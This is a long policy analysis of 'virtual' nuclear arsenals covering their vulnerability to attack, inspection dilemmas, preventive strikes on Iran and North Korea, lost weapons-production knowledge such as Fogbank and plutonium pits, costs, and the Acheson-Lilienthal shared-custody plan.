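Governments would also have to learn how to run the new system safely. By Schelling's account, the United States took about two decades to work out how to keep forces ready without inviting a surprise attack. It began with bombers crowded onto a few airfields and missiles that a single strike could destroy. Governments would start with equally little experience of virtual arsenals, and the first serious crisis might come before they had found the weak points.

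## Attack and inspection: why dormant capabilities are hard to protect

To disarm a missile submarine on patrol, an enemy has to find and destroy the boat or its missiles, or cut the crew off from its commanders. A dismantled weapon has many more weak points. Ford describes a warhead in pieces in a depot, a missile in storage, and a mothballed submarine at a pier. To get that missile back to sea, the country has to reassemble the warhead, restore the missile, transport both to the port, load them, and direct the whole operation. An enemy can prevent this by stopping any one of these steps.

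### One broken step

Suppose six things have to survive an attack: the store of warhead parts, the assembly plant, the missile, the transport, the loading port and the command system. If each has a 90% chance of surviving, independently of the others, the chance that all six survive is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%. To raise this to 90%, each would need a survival chance of more than 98%.

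A second, completely separate chain raises the chance that at least one works to 78%, since the chance that both fail is 47% × 47%, or 22%. The table also shows two variations.

| Arrangement | Chance of producing a weapon |
|---|---|
| One chain of six steps | 53% |
| Two separate chains | 78% |
| Two chains whose surviving parts can replace each other | 94% |
| Two separate chains, with a 20% chance that the attacker knows the layout of both and destroys them | 62% |

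In the third arrangement, a step fails only if both copies of it fail, which has a probability of 1%. This arrangement is much better than two separate chains, but it requires moving parts from one site to another after an attack. In the last arrangement, a single leak can defeat both chains, so the second chain loses much of its benefit.

The defender has to protect every step of rearming because an attacker can choose to strike the weakest one. Ford cites Bruce Blair, the advocate of de-alerting, as admitting that separating warheads from missiles can make an attack more tempting, because the warheads end up in a few storage sites instead of on many launchers. The attacker might be the country that rebuilds first, but it would not need nuclear weapons. Alexei Arbatov, a Russian contributor to Mazarr's 1997 book, worried that conventional weapons could cripple a country's ability to rearm.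 A country with weaker conventional forces therefore has good reason to refuse a virtual arsenal even if its rival accepts the same limits.

### Burying the plants

Drell and Jeanloz would solve this problem by putting the means of rebuilding deep underground, in facilities that are "hardened, buried, and distributed". Trends in technology give them some support. Dodge (2021) reports in *Out of Sight Should Not Mean Out of Reach* that tunnelling has become deeper and cheaper over thirty years, while American means of threatening the hardest targets have not advanced significantly since 1997. A nuclear warhead that explodes a few metres underground needs only a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the yield it would need at the surface to destroy a buried target. But a country that had just rebuilt a few crude bombs would probably lack warheads that could survive hitting the ground.

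Ford objects that the whole system has to survive, and much of it cannot stay in a cave. Trucks have to leave the tunnels, submarines need ports, and commanders need working communications. In the example above, if burial raises the survival chance of the parts store and the assembly plant to 99% each while the other four steps stay at 90%, the chance that the whole chain survives rises only from 53% to 64%. Both superpowers struggled during the Cold War to build command systems that would still work after a nuclear attack, even though the weapons they were protecting were already built and designed to survive an attack.

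Wealthy countries could bury and duplicate more of the chain. Ford sees a possible benefit in the expense, since it would limit the spread of credible virtual arsenals. But it would also leave poorer countries with capabilities visible enough to alarm their neighbours and too fragile to survive an attack.

### What inspectors learn

Hiding the facilities would protect them from attack, but other countries would then have no way to check that they were dormant. An inspector has to know where the parts are and which plants could assemble them, and an attacker needs the same information. Mazarr, who favoured virtual arsenals, called this "a powerful dilemma between verification and survivability" and was not sure it had a solution.

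Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the same conflict prevents many other arms agreements. Governments could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, and could prove their compliance by admitting enough inspectors. They often refuse because the inspectors would also learn things useful in a war, such as how to attack a base or how weak its defenders are. For an agreement to work, monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would do better to use the information against the other.

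In their model, a state that could cheat compares what it might gain with what it would lose if the agreement ended. Leaving out a discount for delay, it complies if

chance of exposure × value of the agreement ≥ chance of success × gain from the new weapons − cost of trying.

Cheating is exposed either when it succeeds, because everyone then sees it, or when monitors catch it first. Suppose a treaty allows each side a hundred weapons and is worth 16 units to a state. An attempt to get a few more costs 2 units and has a 20% chance of success, and the extra weapons might be worth 50. The temptation to cheat is then 0.2 × 50 − 2 = 8, so the state complies if the chance of exposure is at least 8/16, or 50%. Success accounts for 20 percentage points of this, so monitors have to catch 37.5% of the unsuccessful attempts.

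If the treaty instead bans all nuclear weapons, the first few illegal ones matter more. Suppose they are worth 80. The temptation rises to 14, the necessary chance of exposure rises to 87.5%, and the share that monitors have to catch rises to about 84%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the other side would prefer to attack. Only the treaty allowing a hundred weapons could then work. The numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman also conclude that a limit of zero requires closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred.

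Their historical cases show that governments have often worried about this conflict. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they might expose weaknesses, while France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed militarily inferior. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself.

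Iraq in the 1990s is closer to a virtual arsenal. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept the experts and planned to resume when sanctions ended. According to Coe and Vaynman, it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use them in its efforts to overthrow Saddam Hussein. This suspicion had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. American agencies continued to believe, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was pursuing the weapons. The lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, because Iraq was good at hiding things. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no active weapons programmes of these kinds.

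The conflict between inspection and security is milder at some sites than at others. Plants that make fissile material are large and few, and in countries such as Japan they belong to civilian companies with few military secrets, so inspectors can visit them at little risk to the country's security. Turning the material into weapons takes less space and resembles other work with explosives, so inspectors looking for it could need access to many military bases. The assembly plants and parts stores of a deliberate virtual arsenal are in the places a government most wants to keep secret.

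One partial solution is to let inspectors count objects without knowing where each one is. In 1979 the Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah. The Soviet Union could have checked the total by satellite when the shelters were opened, but an attacker would have had to aim at every shelter. The Reagan administration dropped the plan, which had met strong local opposition. Countries might use the same method for sealed containers of warhead parts. A plutonium plant cannot be moved, so the factories would still need some other protection.

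### Why drills look like breakout

A country that never practises rebuilding its weapons cannot be sure it would succeed. But a realistic drill would look much like real rearmament. Specialists would return to their posts, guards would close roads, and convoys would leave the depots. Ford warns that a verification system would have to tell the two apart, and that a drill held during a crisis could start a race to rebuild.

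Frequent drills create the opposite problem, because observers may learn to ignore the signs of real rearmament. If a country drilled four times a year and rearmed once a century, observers would see 400 drills for every real attempt. Before its attack on Israel in October 1973, Egypt had repeatedly exercised its army near the Suez Canal, and Israel had mobilised at great expense in May for an attack that did not come. In October, many Israeli officers mistook the preparations for the real attack for another exercise.

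A treaty could require advance notice of drills, forbid them during crises and let inspectors confirm that crews were using dummy parts instead of fissile material. These rules would make drills much less alarming. But inspectors who watched a whole rehearsal would also learn the order of the steps, how long each one takes and where a delay would do the most damage.

### The logic of preventive attack

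A government can have reason to attack a rival that has done nothing to it yet if it expects the rival to become stronger and doubts that the rival would keep a promise not to use that strength. Both might prefer a settlement today to a war, but the rival could demand better terms once it had nuclear weapons. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Suppose a government gets 50 units from its present settlement with a rival, and expects only 30 if the rival builds the bomb. In a war that destroyed the rival's programme, it would gain 60 units and lose 15, leaving 45. If the government trusted the rival to stay unarmed, it would keep the settlement. If it thinks the probability of a bomb is p, waiting is worth 50 − 20p on average, so attacking is better once p is above 25%.

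A programme that might survive makes an attack less attractive. If the attack fails and the rival arms anyway, the government gets 30 minus the 15 it lost by attacking, which leaves 15. With a 30% chance of failure, attacking is worth 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 15 = 36. The government then attacks only if it thinks the probability of a bomb is above 70%.

Inspections change the value of both waiting and attacking. Suppose the government first puts the probability of a bomb at 50%. Waiting is worth 40 and attacking 36, so it waits. Inspectors then visit and find nothing wrong. The government lowers its estimate to 30%, but the inspection also reveals where everything is, so an attack would be certain to succeed. Waiting is now worth 44 and attacking 45, so it attacks. If the inspection had lowered the estimate to 20%, waiting would have been worth 46, and the government would have waited. Inspection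 that is only partly convincing can therefore leave a dormant programme in more danger than no inspection.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found in 2010 that a government was more likely to attack another country's nuclear programme, or seriously consider attacking it, when the two countries had a history of violent conflict or very different foreign policies, or when the country with the programme was highly autocratic. This fits Fuhrmann's later finding about the risks of racing for a bomb, since a government is quicker to believe that an old enemy is racing. It also means some countries would have to show far more restraint than others to be equally safe.

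### Iran from the 2015 agreement to the war of 2026

Iran is the main test of these arguments. In 2015 it reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, measured here as the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% uranium-235, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium, to enrich with about 5,000 centrifuges, and to stop enriching at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain. It also accepted much closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement left Iran with a latent capability but made it slower to use and easier to monitor.

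President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran started enriching uranium to 60%.

That figure is closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons than it sounds. Enrichment removes the heavier isotope, uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235. That ratio falls to about 26 at 3.67% enrichment, about two-thirds at 60%, and one-ninth at 90%. A plant that has reached 60% has done about 99% of the separation work needed for weapons-grade material. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, put Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

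Iranian officials publicised how far the programme had advanced. Levite and Dalton quote Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who in February 2024 compared it to a car whose engine and gearbox already existed separately. Marco Rubio, Blinken's successor, said that enriching to 60% made Iran "in essence a threshold nuclear weapon state".

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of this uranium on 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60% enrichment, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten of the agency's significant quantities. Iran would still have had to enrich it further and make a working device.

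Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, the day of that estimate. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June, and Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day of the attack, but the bombing prevented them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel also killed several nuclear scientists during the twelve-day campaign. The United States joined in on 22 June, dropping its largest conventional penetrating bombs on Fordow and Natanz and firing cruise missiles at Isfahan.

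Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that all three enrichment plants known to have been operating were destroyed or badly damaged. Fordow was built inside a mountain, but that did not keep it working. The uranium may have fared better, since containers are much easier to move and hide than halls of centrifuges, but Iran has not said what happened to it.

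A second war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Their targets included nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported that President Trump signed an initial agreement on 17 June under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions. New attacks soon interrupted the agreement. The two governments then agreed to stop the attacks and meet again, according to a US official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*.

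The talks had stalled by the end of September. In a Politico report reprinted by the Carnegie Endowment, Trump described his choice as "We blow them up or make a deal." But on 9 November, Salem (2026) wrote in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* that Trump was giving his clearest indication yet that diplomacy could avert another major escalation.

On 19 November, Murphy reported that Iran had not admitted the IAEA to any of the bombed sites since June 2025. In the previous quarter, inspectors had worked only at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to Reuters, the agency also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

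EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran defended its refusal by citing security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. The explanation may be partly an excuse, but it also matches Coe and Vaynman's argument. If the uranium survived, its unknown location is now its best protection against another strike, but it also means that no outside government can be sure Iran is not using it.

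### Did latency fail, provoke or lack reassurance?

Iran had enough nearly weapons-grade uranium for ten bombs and still suffered two major attacks in nine months. This is strong evidence that a short breakout time does not protect a country by itself. It is weaker evidence that latency failed to deter attacks in earlier years. Israel considered bombing Iran's plants around 2010 to 2012 but did not, and Iran enriched uranium to 60% for four years before the attack of June 2025. Fear that Iran would rush to build a bomb may have contributed to that delay, as may Iran's missiles, American objections and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah, which could fire thousands of rockets at Israel.

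A harsher interpretation is that Iran's latent capability provoked the attack. Israel named the nuclear programme as its main reason in 2025, and a breakout time of a year would have given it much less cause to attack. The programme was probably the motive, but Israel probably attacked when it did because Iran was militarily weak. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October, which made an attack much less dangerous. The second war is harder to blame on a short breakout time, because the first had already wrecked the known enrichment plants.

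Fuhrmann's theory suggests that Iran lacked restraint, since its 60% enrichment had no convincing civilian purpose. This explanation can become circular if every country that is attacked is then judged to have lacked restraint. Fuhrmann partly avoids this problem because he reached his verdict on Iran before the June attack.

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran was also in negotiations, with another round due two days after Israel attacked. Outsiders could see that Iran had stopped short of a bomb, but they could not be sure that it wouldn't build one later.

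Iran lacked reassurance too. It had accepted a long breakout time and close inspection in 2015, and the United States left the agreement while Iran was complying. After that, Iran had little reason to expect that giving up its uranium would bring lasting safety or relief from sanctions. A country needs some assurance that its rivals will not use its openness to attack it, or accept its concessions and then resume pressure.

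This version of the third explanation fits the record best. No one bombed Iran's plants while both sides observed the 2015 agreement, and the danger grew as first the United States and then Iran stopped honoring its commitments. But the agreement was in full operation for little more than two years, too short a time to show that such an arrangement would have lasted. Iran's support for armed groups and its hostility to Israel would have remained sources of conflict even if the nuclear question had been settled.

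### North Korea's way through

North Korea went through a similar period of danger and eventually built nuclear weapons. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992, when inspectors found signs that it had separated plutonium at Yongbyon without declaring it. It refused them further access and announced it would leave the treaty. By June 1994 the United States had a plan to bomb Yongbyon.

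Kim Young-sam, the South Korean president, pleaded with the American ambassador and President Clinton to stop, saying that a war would kill countless people and ruin the economy. Park and Kidron (2026), in *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)*, consider this the decisive difference from the Middle East, where Israel was willing to use force against Iraq, Syria and Iran and accept the consequences. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Kim said privately fourteen years later that he regretted his choice.

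They correctly identify what protected North Korea, though they probably give Kim too much of the credit. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that same month and returned with the outline of a deal, which gave Clinton an alternative to bombing. Attacking North Korea also risked far worse retaliation, because Seoul lies within range of its artillery. Israel's raids on single reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 brought no retaliation on that scale. Bombing did not always stop a programme, either. After the 1981 raid, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons work in secret until the Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed ended it.

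North Korea's plutonium programme was dormant for eight years under an agreement of October 1994. The country shut down its reactor and left about 8,000 spent fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for several bombs, at Yongbyon under IAEA monitoring. When the agreement collapsed in late 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it began separating the plutonium the following year. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Inspectors had known where the rods were, but an attack on the rods would have been extremely dangerous because North Korea could have retaliated against Seoul.

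Conventional weapons protected North Korea's latent nuclear capability until it had nuclear weapons. Iran relied on missiles and allied militias for similar protection, but by 2025 these were too weak to prevent an attack. A virtual arsenal may need strong conventional forces to protect it, which would make it much less attractive to countries that want nuclear latency because their conventional forces are weak.

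The comparison also gives threatened governments a reason to hurry through the latent stage. In October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Iran's supreme leader and former defence minister under President Mohammad Khatami, said on television that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* opens its reassessment of Iranian nuclear policy with his remark.

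## Keeping an unused capability in working order

A country can lose a dormant weapons capability even if nobody attacks it. Specialists retire, records go missing and equipment wears out, and a government that never uses the capability may not notice. Schell based weaponless deterrence on the idea that the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons would always survive. Some of that knowledge is very durable, but the knowledge needed to turn a design into a working weapon is much less so.

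### Physics, procedures and skill

Published physics lasts longest, because libraries everywhere hold copies and universities teach it for reasons unrelated to weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an American test of how far published physics can take a beginner. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired three young physicists who knew nothing about bomb design and gave them only unclassified sources. They did not have to build a bomb, but within about three years they had a paper design that weapons experts considered credible.

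Written records, such as drawings, process instructions and test reports, last as long as somebody stores them and can find them. Most are secret, so few copies exist, and they were written for trained readers.

Skill is harder to store because much of it is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* describes how MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish this from explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy. A recipe can tell a cook to knead dough until it is ready, but beginners learn what "ready" feels like by kneading beside someone who knows.

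The physicists of the Manhattan Project underestimated how much engineering work the bomb would require. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

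Later nuclear powers also found that information was not enough. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years after August 1945 to test its own. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but took more than five years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947. Both countries spent much of that time producing fissile material, so missing skills explain only part of the delays.

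Skill decays first because it exists only in the people who have it, and they can pass it on only while they are still working. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), a physicist says that a newcomer to weapons design takes five to ten years to become truly productive. If a laboratory's last experienced designers will retire in fifteen years and a newcomer needs ten years working with them, the laboratory has to hire within five years, while it still has a full staff and no obvious problem.

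### Relearning how to make plutonium cores

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores, or pits, of American warheads. It closed in 1989 because of severe contamination, partway through producing cores for the W88, a submarine missile warhead. According to Ford, officials at first saw no particular need for more cores. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, they realised they would have to keep removing W88 cores from the stockpile for examination and had no way to replace them.

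Los Alamos took on the work. It had to develop partly new processes to meet stricter health and environmental rules than Rocky Flats had faced, and it delivered its first new core in 2003. One of the new methods had slightly changed how the core performed, which mattered because the W88 design leaves little margin for error. The laboratory also had to show, without exploding one, that the core would work. The core passed its quality review in 2007, eighteen years after Rocky Flats closed.

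The laboratory regards this as a triumph. Many of the people who had worked in the weapons complex in 1989 were still there to help. One expert told Ford that relearning the work after ten years had been really hard, and wondered whether it would be possible after twenty or fifty. Los Alamos made about thirty W88 cores over the next few years and then stopped again.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, another warhead for submarine missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s, and in the early 1990s decided to end production and dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76, and then found that it could no longer make Fogbank.

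The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, blamed poor records and the departure of almost all the expert staff. Engineers built a new process for making Fogbank, but its product did not match the original. The problem had become a crisis by 2007, when the refurbishment was due to start. The engineers succeeded in 2008, at first without knowing why. Later study showed that the old process had accidentally introduced an impurity that the material needed, and that the new process had left it out. Workers now add the impurity on purpose.

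In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe. It said it had faced the normal difficulties of starting complex production from scratch, made worse by retirements. If that is true, the case is more worrying for a virtual arsenal. The old plant had worked partly by luck, which ended when it closed. Its workers did not know about the impurity, so even a perfect record of what they knew would have left it out.

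Critics of the weapons laboratories draw a different lesson from the loss of Fogbank. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that officials used it to argue for designing new warheads, when they only had to give Fogbank production some priority. The critics are right that the laboratories have an interest in such stories, and Ford's account relies heavily on interviews with laboratory staff. But the delay was real, and the government could wait a year for a refurbished warhead because it had thousands of others, which a country rebuilding from nothing would not have.

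### Core production in 2025 and 2026

The United States is still trying to restore regular core production. Since 2018 it has planned to make 30 cores a year at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant on the Savannah River in South Carolina. GAO wrote in 2023 that this was probably the NNSA's largest investment in weapons production so far. The law required at least 10 cores in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the agency had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification.

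The targets have since risen. In a February 2026 memo, the NNSA told Los Alamos to reach 60 cores a year by the end of 2028 and to be able to increase production to 100, according to Liang (2026) in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. In April, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that the laboratory had "just begun" production and gave a goal of 80 a year by 2030, as Sarah Salem (2026) reported in *EnergySec*.

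Liang reports that the Savannah River plant is due in September 2035, 46 years after Rocky Flats closed. In October 2026 the NNSA set the budget for the plant's main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). In 2021 the agency expected the project to cost $6.9 billion to $11.1 billion.

Other parts of the complex have similar trouble. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) found that the NNSA's large construction projects were a combined $4.8 billion over budget and 30 years late by June 2025, up from $2.1 billion and nine years in 2023. Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026) adds that the agency still had no integrated schedule for its plutonium work, though GAO had recommended one in 2020. But in November 2026 the agency approved a Tennessee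 plant to resume making a special alloy after a twenty-year gap, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026).

These delays are a poor guide to how long the United States would need in an emergency, because it has worked at a peacetime pace, under peacetime safety rules, with a large arsenal already in place. Some experts doubt that it needs the new cores at all. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, cite a study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government. The study found that the plutonium in American warheads is ageing slowly and that this does not call the warheads' present performance into question. Still, the delays show that money, old records and a working weapons laboratory are not enough to replace a lost production line quickly.

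### Keeping people and keeping them in practice

The American weapons workforce was already old in the 1990s. Ford cites a commission that reported in 1999 that 20% of American scientists and engineers were over 50, compared with 34% in the weapons complex. About 60% of the designers at Los Alamos were between 50 and 65. The complex was losing people to retirement at a rate 60 to 150% higher than in the general economy.

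Designers told Ford that each generation learns the craft from the one before, much as apprentices learn a trade, by doing the work. During the Cold War, the laboratories could offer recruits difficult problems and a sense that the country depended on the answers. A country with a virtual arsenal would have to recruit equally good people even though they would not be building weapons.

Other nuclear powers keep their staff in practice by continuing to produce warheads. An American official testified in 1998 that Russia continually took apart and remade its warheads, so that none was more than ten or fifteen years old. Britain produces its warheads slowly so that each project lasts longer. By 2005 its weapons workforce had fallen to about a third of its Cold War peak, and it then began hiring 1,000 scientists. A treaty that banned finished weapons would rule out the Russian method and make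 the British one suspicious. Workers could practise with substitute materials, but they would learn less about the real ones.

Governments could reduce the problem by choosing a simpler weapon. Experts told Ford that France tested a simplified version of its main warhead in the 1990s so that it could keep making the warhead without further tests. One American expert compared the choice to rebuilding either an advanced fighter jet or a biplane. In both American cases, engineers had the harder task of reproducing a sophisticated design to its original standard. A heavy, inefficient bomb would require less of the skill that is lost without practice, though it might not fit on the available missiles.

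The armed forces also forget skills they neglect. In 2007 an American bomber flew across the country without its crew knowing that it carried nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Air Force investigators traced the mistake to declining attention to nuclear work since 1991. Bruce Blair expected more such errors if crews with no recent practice had to return nuclear forces to high alert quickly.

### The cost of standing ready

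American experience suggests that a country without nuclear weapons would not spend much less on the capacity to make them than a country that has them. After President George H. W. Bush's unilateral cuts of 1991, the United States halved its rate of weapons production, but Ford reports that the size and cost of the nuclear weapons complex hardly changed. Most of the money went on fixed costs.

Suppose a weapons complex costs 100 units a year, of which 90 pay for buildings, guards, safety systems and permanent staff, and 10 vary with output. Halving production saves 5 units and stopping it saves 10, so the government still pays 90 units a year when the complex produces nothing.

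A virtual arsenal might need larger factories than a small finished one. A country that has 300 weapons and replaces each core after sixty years needs five new cores a year. A country that has no weapons but wants to be able to build 300 in six months must be able to make cores at a rate of 600 a year, 120 times as many. That ratio is the life of a core divided by the time allowed for rebuilding, so it is the same for an arsenal of any size.

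RAND's virtual abolition called for the ability to produce as many as one or two thousand weapons within months. Making 1,000 cores in six months would require 25 times the production rate that the United States now plans, which is 80 a year. Keeping backup plants in case of attack would add to the cost.

A country with a modest goal would need much less production capacity. To build ten weapons in six months, it would need to be able to make only 20 cores a year. It could also keep finished cores in storage, as in Mazarr's version of a virtual arsenal, and would then need factories mainly for the parts that wear out. But Ford notes that stockpiled components would be easy to hide, so they would also help a country that wanted to cheat.

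Keeping an unused capability funded is politically difficult. Peter Wilson, who co-wrote RAND's study, expected a virtual arsenal's success to make governments lose interest in it. The United States has let readiness slip even while it had thousands of weapons. It officially required its Nevada test site to be able to resume nuclear testing within two years, but according to Ford, the site's readiness had long been partly theoretical.

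### Disarmament by forgetting

A country that neglects its ability to rebuild nuclear weapons could eventually lose it without any government deciding to give it up. Ford says some disarmament advocates find virtual arsenals attractive for this reason. The nuclear powers would be reassured enough to give up their weapons because they expected to be able to rebuild them, and would later discover that they had forgotten how.

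In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Nick Ritchie (2023) treats a weapons complex as a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. He argues that making disarmament as irreversible as possible means taking the whole system apart, and he would have governments plan for the erosion of tacit knowledge as part of that process. Perkovich and Acton reject the objection that nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented. They reply that no human creation can be disinvented, but that people have banned and got rid of others, such as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

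The advantage of planned forgetting over neglect is that everyone knows about it. If a government neglects its capability, both it and its rivals may still believe that it could build a weapon in six months. The NNSA did not learn that it could not make Fogbank until it needed some. A virtual arsenal that has decayed unnoticed can deter others for years, then fail the first time its owner tries to use it in a crisis.

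If the last nuclear weapons experts died without successors, an industrial country could still use the published physics to relearn how to make a crude bomb over several years. Inspectors also need weapons experts to recognise a secret programme, so losing them would make such a programme harder to detect as well as harder to carry out. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have had its international authority do research on atomic explosives so that it would be the first to know of any new danger.

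### Forgetting at different speeds

Countries would probably lose their unused expertise at different rates. Ford suggests that a dictatorship could order its specialists to stay, while a democracy would have to compete with private employers for them. Countries with simple designs would lose less than countries with complicated ones. Without breaking any rule, one side could slowly become able to rebuild much faster than its rivals, who might not find out until a crisis.

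Mazarr called such long-term differences "a rather easy problem to solve". He argued that an advantage of a few hundred weapons would not let any country destroy its opponent's forces in a first strike. Ford replied that several hundred weapons could make a tremendous difference against some countries, and that decay could also delay a country's first weapon by months or years.

The timing model for a reconstitution race supports Ford. In its case of equal lead times, the country that starts first is the only one armed for two months. If its rival then discovers a problem like Fogbank that adds a year to the rival's lead time, the monopoly grows to fourteen months. At twenty weapons a month, the first country will have about 280 before its rival has any. Mazarr thought a difference of a few hundred weapons was harmless, but in this case one side has no weapons at all.

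His argument works better for the arsenals he had in mind. If both countries keep finished warheads in storage and can mount them within days, losing manufacturing skill makes little difference at first. JASON's finding that plutonium ages slowly suggests that stored cores could last a long time. But many modern warheads also use tritium, a radioactive gas, half of which decays about every twelve years, and the United States has had to arrange a new supply. Storing finished warheads therefore postpones the problem of unequal decay, perhaps by decades, while a country that keeps only factories faces it from the beginning.

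Countries could narrow the gap by agreeing on simple designs before they disarm, or by periodically showing one another that their plants still work. But a new design might require nuclear tests, and a demonstration would reveal weaknesses as well as strengths.

### AI and the archive

Los Alamos has begun using AI to slow the loss of written knowledge. Its archives contain millions of documents from eight decades, including production records from Rocky Flats, and the project's manager calculated that a person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue them. The laboratory's new search tool, Terrier, uses language models to summarise and index the documents. Researchers can ask it questions and get relevant documents from a collection of more than two million.

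Terrier helps most with written procedures that nobody could find. The laboratory still has to record the skills that experts have not written down. Over eight years, its staff have made more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, a former nuclear test director, says that he and his colleagues were too busy during the testing years to record what they knew, and that much of that knowledge is now gone. A search tool cannot recover unrecorded knowledge, although it might help engineers notice a clue in old measurements, such as an unexplained impurity.

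AI could have a larger effect if it made training faster. In the earlier example, cutting a newcomer's training from ten years to five would let the laboratory put off hiring for ten years instead of five. Newcomers would still need experienced people to learn from and plants to practise in.

Better archives could also widen the differences between countries. A former nuclear power with thorough records and a good system for searching them would lose its capability more slowly than one with few records. Its rivals would find this advantage hard to detect, because the documents are secret and the search system looks like any other computer.

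## Placing a dormant capability under shared custody

Countries that keep their dormant capabilities separately have to worry about who could rebuild fastest, and they may guess wrong. They could instead place the capability under shared custody, so that no single party can use or restore it without the consent of others. The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* made the first detailed proposal in March 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. A group of consultants around the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote it for a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and it is commonly known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

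### A balance between hosts

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make material for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. Governments and companies could do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. The consultants rejected the obvious alternative, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, because they thought inspectors could not control dangerous plants that remained in the hands of rival governments. Under their plan, cheating would also be easier to recognise, because any uranium mine outside the authority would be illegal, and an inspector who found one would not have to prove what its owner meant to do with the uranium.

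However, the authority's plants had to be on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants admitted that the authority could not defend a plant against the army of its host, and that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token". They relied instead on a charter that would spread plants and stockpiles among the powers, so that a country which seized those on its territory would know that others could do the same. Ford sees this as an early form of weaponless deterrence.

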